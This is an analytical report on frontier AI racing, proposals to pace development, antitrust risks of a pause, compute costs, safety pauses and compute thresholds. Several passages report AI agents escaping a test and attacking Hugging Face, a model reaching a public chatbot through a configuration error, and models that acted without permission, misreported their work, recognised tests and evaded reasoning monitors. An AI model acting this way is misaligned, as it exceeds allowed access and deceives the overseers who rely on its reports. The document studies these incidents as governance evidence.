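|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers, courts or regulators punish careless developers, so that a developer that races against a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4. With this low advantage from racing, being careful is the best reply to a careful rival, and a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

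Among the other conditions, a shared upside raises the 3, low exposure raises the 0, and a shared downside lowers the 1. Trust is the developer's confidence that its rival will be careful. None of these conditions requires a small number of developers, though trust is harder to build among many.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that developers and countries face a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing may not be in the racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and increases several risks for the racer.

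Amodei thinks competition can produce a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually became much more interested in the practice. A monopolist wouldn't have to worry about losing staff to a rival with better safety practices. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also objects that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI.

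Customers can also punish a careless developer by switching to a competitor, if there is one. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that a near-monopoly would weaken this pressure, so regulators would need to set standards for safety and reliability. But even in a competitive market, customers mostly leave over faults that harm them. They have less reason to leave a developer whose agents attack someone else's computers, so competition is a weak defence against the worst risks.

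### Shared faults and private power

When many organisations use the same model, they share its faults. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious hidden fault in a given year. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. If 20 hospitals use each of five independent models, there is about a 5% chance that at least 20 fail, but almost no chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with five models, hospitals whose systems still work can help the others.

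A larger market protects users from shared faults only if the models in it differ. Products from different companies may have the same faults, because developers train on similar data and imitate each other's outputs, and many products use the same open-weight model.

Copies of one model can also act together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents ran on a single internal OpenAI model. This shows how a fault in one developer's system can affect many agents at once, though it doesn't prove that using one model caused the attack.

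Concentration also gives a few companies power over how a general-purpose technology develops. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that advanced AI could let developers accumulate more power than ordinary competition policy is designed to handle. A company whose systems did much of an economy's cognitive work could influence governments as well as prices. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that AI's need for computing tends to concentrate economic power, though he didn't think it would leave only one or a few companies.

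Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing it. Karpf's objection would hold even if Amodei's concern were sincere, because a slowdown that protects the public might also protect the leader's position.

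### The calls to slow down in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a rough test of whether a small group of developers can coordinate. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they didn't request a pause.

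The people urging international coordination to pace automated AI research included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google researcher who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

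Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier developer, coordinating safety standards and limits on progress among developers in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

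| Chief executive | Response | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with the call for pacing | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed publicly | None reported |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Responded without endorsing the call | None reported |

Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of new models, but it would also widen the gap between what developers have and what their rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes restraint harder to sustain.

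Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Zuckerberg thought developers already had a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. Meta has enough money and chips to stay near the frontier, so its absence would weaken any agreement among the other four.

### What did they actually agree to?

The developers didn't announce a common limit on training compute, model capability or the speed of research. Individual companies paused some of their own work, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. OpenAI's promise was useful, but competition alone can lead one company to copy another's safety practice.

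By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also pointed to a voluntary White House accord that called for similar steps across the industry, and to an incident hotline between the United States and China. He proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own development. In December, thezvi wrote that developers weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

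Because the field is small, four chief executives were able to take a public position in a day, but its size did little to overcome the other obstacles. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and the state-run *China Daily* complained that the proposed framework excluded China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

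A speed limit on self-improving AI would also be hard to verify. Amodei compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Having few developers reduces the number of sites to inspect, but inspectors would still need access to them.

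### Why competition law makes a pause risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements, including simple promises between rivals to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification. They could treat a joint decision to delay better AI models the same way.

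*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, which would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

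| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Moderate | One developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | High, possibly illegal per se | Lawyers may advise against joining |
| A law requires developers to pause | Low | Congress has to pass it |

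The promises and checks that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, given the scale of the danger, but a company that loses could owe three times the damages.

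Other lawyers are more optimistic. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers should have emphasised joint safety protocols and described slower releases as a side effect. That wording could matter a great deal in court.

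Official guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They still hadn't replaced them as of July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would make the subscriptions less valuable. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for rules. Because no limit or timetable has been published, they may find it hard to prove that the companies made an agreement.

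CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate between developers or issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed it as a ruse. A waiver limited to sharing test results and incident reports would be hard to use for fixing prices. A waiver that let developers agree to limit training or releases would do more for safety, but it would also give the leading developers a legal way to stop competing.

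### Would imitation undo an agreement?

Even a lawful agreement among the leaders to slow down would last only as long as they stayed ahead of everyone else. If they are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *v* of their usual speed while followers continue at full speed, the followers catch up after *L*/(1 − *v*) months. An eight-month lead, roughly the American advantage over Chinese models in May 2026, would last eight months if the leaders stopped completely and 16 if they halved their speed.

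In both cases, the frontier ends up eight months behind where it would have been. Going slowly makes the agreement last longer, but it doesn't add to the total delay. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, but the leaders can't provide that alone if their followers don't slow down.

If the leading developers agreed to slow down, followers probably wouldn't keep up their pace, because they would have less to copy. To pass the leaders, they would also have to pay for experiments that nobody else had done. High costs therefore give such an agreement some protection at the frontier, especially against small open-weight developers, but much less against Meta or a Chinese developer with government support.

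Pauses by the leading developers give little protection against the spread of capabilities that already exist, because matching an older model keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Once another developer publishes the weights of a matching model, nobody can recall the copies. A pause can give defenders time to prepare, but if last year's model was already dangerous, more people will have an equally capable one by the time the pause ends.

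Anthropic wants to slow followers down by restricting chip exports to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. Both measures could extend the leaders' advantage, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while a follower sprints to catch up. The follower in that model stops when it becomes more afraid of a disaster, and having fewer chips does not make it stop.

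## Does the need to earn back the spending weaken safety work?

A developer that finds a fault in a new model can delay its release until the fault is fixed, without any agreement with its rivals. But its computing contracts stay in force during the delay, so it keeps paying for chips that may sit idle. Critics of the build-out worry that this gives developers a reason to cut safety work short.

### What a month of delay costs

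Long contracts make a pause more expensive because the developer's compute bill stays the same, whereas a developer that rented its chips by the month could return them and stop paying.

Anthropic's compute expenses were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. If a pause in training idled a third of that capacity, Anthropic would pay about $1.1 billion a month for idle chips. The one-third figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since most of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use.

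This cost will grow with Anthropic's commitments. Payments will average almost $120 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, or about $10 billion a month, so leaving a third of the computing capacity idle would waste about $3.3 billion a month. That is about a fifth of the monthly revenue Anthropic forecasts for 2028, the same share as today. If revenue reaches only half the forecast, the share doubles to about 40%. The commitments therefore make a delay much harder to afford mainly if sales fall well short of the forecast.

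However, the developer may use the chips for other work during a delay. A month's delay therefore costs *G* − *A* − *U*, where *G* is the profit the new model would have earned that month, *A* is any compute payment the developer avoids, and *U* is what the chips earn in other work. For example, *G* might be $1.5 billion, and the chips might cost $1.1 billion a month under contract.

| What happens to the chips | Payments avoided (*A*) | Value of other work (*U*) | Cost of a month's delay |
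|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hands them back | $1.1 billion | – | $0.4 billion |
| They stand idle under a binding contract | – | – | $1.5 billion |
| They serve customers and just earn their rent | – | $1.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| They replace short-term capacity that costs 50% more | – | $1.65 billion | A gain of $0.15 billion |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's position in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a premium. A third of that quarter's compute cost about $3.3 billion. Anthropic could in principle have stopped training on those chips, used them to serve customers and bought much less at short notice, but the switch takes time, and a two-week pause may be too short for it.

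The case in the second row becomes more realistic once capacity is plentiful. The pressure to ship would then be strongest in a slump, when a developer has spare chips, weak sales and nervous lenders. All the evidence from 2026 comes from a period of shortage, so it can't show how developers would behave in a slump.

A developer that pauses can also lose its position in the market. If a new model would normally stay ahead of its rivals for four months, a one-month delay removes a quarter of the time in which its developer can charge a premium. This is true even if the developer uses all its chips for other work during the delay, but it loses little if its rivals are delayed too.

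### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required a pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

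The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to adopting the stricter set on its own, because it reasons that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

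Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no company could implement some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic discussed cost only briefly. It had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold for more capable models.

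Competition clearly mattered in Anthropic's decision to ease its safety restrictions. The company blamed "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

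There is much less evidence that compute bills caused the change. Anthropic was already planning a rapid expansion in February, and its finances may have influenced the decision. But it signed its ten-year Amazon contract in April and its SpaceXAI contracts between May and October, as Hindustan Times reports, after it had dropped the pledge.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people had assumed. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and no outside body had to approve any of them.

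### Compute for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, one of the two, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and press reports said it never came close to receiving the promised 20%.

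The team that was meant to use the chips lasted less than a year, though OpenAI could argue that it still has time because the four years don't end until 2027. OpenAI later repeated the 20% figure for a broader range of work, which BTW Media calls security research. Outsiders can't check whether it has kept this second promise, because OpenAI publishes no accounts.

Keeping the original promise would take less than 1% of OpenAI's compute today if that compute has grown at least threefold a year since mid-2023, because the promise covered a fifth of what the company had then. In 2023, however, chips were scarce and the safety team had to compete with products for them. Scarcity makes a training pause cheaper, because the chips can serve customers instead, but it makes safety research more expensive, because every chip used for research could be earning money.

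Some safety costs are now part of running a frontier model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's most capable models for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, so monitoring $1 billion of inference would add about $200 million. Although the estimate is OpenAI's own, it is better evidence than a pledge because the company describes it as a cost it already bears.

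It is harder to say whether the companies' total safety budgets are large. Anthropic's accounts combine safety research with the rest of its R&D. A safety budget could also grow in dollars every year while shrinking as a share of total spending.

### What a prospectus can prove

Anthropic described some of the pressure in its prospectus. It acknowledged that new models could develop so quickly that it might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also wrote that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model "at significant expense" if a fault emerged after release, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

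These passages describe a company that expects to have less time for testing and believes it must not fall behind. They show that Anthropic knows about the pressure, but they are weak evidence of whether it has given in. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common.

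Investors can also push a company towards caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said investors' more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" might affect Anthropic's ability to grow. A developer with $900 billion of commitments would suffer badly if a disaster drove away its customers or led a government to shut its models down. It has less reason to worry about a small chance of an enormous disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

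### Pauses and a shelved model

The strongest evidence that developers will accept delays comes from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

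OpenAI gave no total for that cost. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued, and cites experts who estimated that the compute for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is trivial for a company planning to spend $50 billion on compute in a year.

In September, a model OpenAI was training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI may not have broken that rule, because this alert may not have been serious enough, but it responded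 much more slowly than the rule might have led outsiders to expect.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search for weaknesses in its training systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that had given models limited internet access, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

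If each pause had idled a third of OpenAI's compute, the two pauses together would have cost about $1.1 billion, or 2% of its planned spending for the year. The actual cost was probably lower, because OpenAI had other work for the chips.

OpenAI also scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

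Other developers have made similar decisions. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

### What the companies released afterwards

| Decision | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
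| Anthropic pauses riskier training | Several weeks | It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models in September | 11 days | It resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | About two and a half to seven weeks past the planned date | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

None of these delays lasted long. OpenAI restarted its largest run six days before the September release. On the day of the release, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said developers must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when they aren't confident enough in a model's safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

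The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because we can compare its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. In OpenAI's own safety assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about equally well on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

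Poor reporting was one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. OpenAI may have reduced this fault in the new model, but the published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model. OpenAI also tightened containment and monitoring during the delay. But the new model was more capable than the one customers already had, and it wasn't clearly better behaved. In thezvi's view, OpenAI is losing ground, because the new model is better at recognising tests and still gets similar scores.

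Outsiders can't fully check the security work either. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The delay did little visible damage to OpenAI's business. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI announced a price per token 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's and claimed the top score on a test of professional work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A delay of a few weeks, at a time when Anthropic had also paused some of its training, seems affordable even for a company with very large commitments.

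### Why these cases can't isolate the effect of spending

Spending, competition and the models' capabilities all rose together in 2026, and each could change how much care a company takes. Their effects are hard to separate because nobody can observe OpenAI with the same models and rivals but lower spending. Anthropic might have dropped its pledge even if it had committed to half as much spending, since it cited its rivals' actions as the reason.

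The reasons for the pauses would also have been strong at any level of spending. OpenAI stopped training after its models had attacked another company or escaped their restrictions, and while state officials were investigating. GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any harm occurred. But a model that ignores limits and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act too. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

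The public record is also selective, because companies announce pauses but seldom announce that they shortened a test or never considered a delay. Counting announced pauses may therefore make the industry look more cautious than it is. Counting only broken or withdrawn promises would have the opposite bias, and it would miss companies that never promised anything.

The best-documented pauses of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely much more on outside money than Google and Meta do. If the need to earn back spending were the main influence on safety decisions, Google and Meta should delay more readily, because they can cover a delay from advertising profits. The pauses are therefore slight evidence that this need is not the main influence, though the pattern may just reflect the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and how much the two companies disclosed about them.

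### Who can overrule the investors?

All four companies below limit what ordinary shareholders or investors can demand, though in different ways.

| Company | Who has the final say | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its founders, through a special share, and a trust that elects most directors | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board | Much of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value |
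| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Nobody can stop him if he wants to hurry |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | Nobody can stop him if he wants to hurry |

The emphasis in Anthropic's governance has shifted from independent experts toward its founders. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders as giving up control of the board to experts with a limited financial stake in the company's success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, but the founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Thezvi expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*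 (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust seven people to do the right thing.

Founder control protects a founder who wants to rush a model as much as one who wants to delay it, so its effect on safety depends on the founder. A foundation or a trust can in theory restrain both investors and executives, but legal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, and he was back within five days.

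Much of the financial pressure doesn't come through shareholder votes. Google and Amazon can demand their minimum payments no matter who controls Anthropic's board. Employees who hold shares care about the price, and so does a company that expects to raise more money. Investors without a vote can still refuse to buy the next issue of shares. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told R&D World that frontier AI companies would "need access to capital" and that the public market suited them well.

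OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027. Altman had signalled in September that it wouldn't go ahead amid growing safety risks. While OpenAI stays private, it doesn't have to publish quarterly reports, in which delaying a model could lead to weaker results, but its private investors also expect a return.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. This sounds much firmer than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, when it declined to commit to its strictest safeguards unilaterally. It is also firmer than the prospectus, in which thezvi found that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the speech, Amodei set no threshold for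 a pause and no penalty for breaking the promise.

Anthropic expected to receive $79.4 billion from its public offering, which would pay for idle training chips for six years at $1.1 billion a month. But a rival with a better model could take many of its customers long before then.

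## Can outsiders still test and supervise frontier systems?

A developer's promise to take its time is more credible if outsiders can check it. High costs make checking easier, because a project that needs a gigawatt of power and hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide. But they also make it harder, because few outsiders can afford to build a comparable model or test one thoroughly.

### Why governments count compute

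*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Governments can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. They can restrict access to it, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. They can also measure it, because chips have known speeds. An algorithm is much harder to control once someone publishes it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

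The concentrated supply chain makes supervision easier, since a government that wants to know who is buying advanced chips has few sellers to ask. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which also gives regulators plenty of warning.

It may be possible to hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A more ordinary problem is that outsiders can find a data centre without learning what it is computing. To learn that, they would need the owner to monitor and report how customers use the chips, which raises privacy concerns.

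Sastry and colleagues think governments can't simply wait until a model is finished and then regulate how people use it. A copy runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can steal it or its developer can publish it. Training is often the last stage at which a project is large enough for governments to detect.

### How the thresholds work

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has adopted the same 10²⁶ threshold. A 2023 federal order also required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the US government has since revoked it.

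A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on H100s working at a quarter of full speed, which costs $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $220 million. These sums are large for a university but small for a frontier developer. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could reach the EU threshold in under eight hours if it used all its chips at a quarter of full speed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers to report these totals. Regulators can do a rough check by counting chips. A developer that had 10,000 H100s for 30 days had 7.2 million chip-hours, which is too few to reach 10²⁵ at a quarter of full speed but could be enough to pass it at half speed, so the check can't settle close cases.

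### A model that slips under the line

Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. As algorithms improve, other developers can match it with less compute. The table shows the compute needed if it falls threefold a year, the commonly cited rate, and if it falls tenfold a year, which better fits the evidence on developers who follow the leaders.

| Years later | Operations needed, falling 3-fold a year | Operations needed, falling 10-fold a year |
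|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

At either rate, a developer can match the model by the third year without crossing the EU threshold. At the faster rate, the run costs only about $220,000, even if chips haven't improved.

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU threshold. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, using a third of the threshold.

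A fixed threshold also ends up covering too many developers. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, including many that are nowhere near the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. That would exempt the smaller developers, but also more of the cheap, capable models in the table.

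Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to identify the leading developers, they should raise it as training runs grow. But they should lower it as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

The European Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, but the Act has no formula for doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that this leaves open how experts would choose the new figure. Proposals for international agreements differ widely on where to set limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal would also regulate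 clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

### Capability that arrives after training

Developers can also get more from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute per answer. None of the threshold regimes Ansari examined imposes duties tied to inference.

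*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by *a* log *T* + *b* log *I*, where *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute, and *a* and *b* are weights, though it calls this measure imperfect. With equal weights, a developer couldn't escape regulation by cutting training compute a hundredfold and raising inference compute a hundredfold, because its score would stay the same. But regulators would have to choose the weights, which is hard because extra reasoning helps far more with mathematics than with recalling facts. They would also have to decide how much inference to count for an open-weight model, since users can run it for as long as they can pay.

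Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, such as requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Commercial technology exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a technically advanced state running its own models. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

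Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, but high costs make that scrutiny harder to carry out.

### The gap between universities and companies

In a 2024 survey of machine-learning research, Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become less common in compute-intensive work, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics were turning instead to models that companies had already trained. The survey can't show that compute alone caused this, since companies were also hiring researchers away with high salaries. Marciniak cites it as evidence that unequal access to compute threatens independent scrutiny. He adds that reliance on free cloud credits may steer universities towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

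A university group with 64 H100s running at a quarter of full speed would need almost 20 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Training GPT-4.5 took about 38 times as many operations. No plausible grant would pay for such a group to repeat a frontier training run to check a company's claims about it.

Most safety research doesn't require training a frontier model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold it. A well-equipped university can therefore run and modify a model of that size, even though it could not have trained one.

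### What does a test cost?

Testing the newest models is getting more expensive too. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in this cost for frontier models. At that rate, a benchmark run that costs $10,000 today would cost between $90,000 and $3.2 million in two years. In 2026, all the attempts on one set of open mathematics problems together used more than $220,000 of compute.

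Some important tests are still cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a realistic simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). At that price, a university department could run hundreds of attempts.

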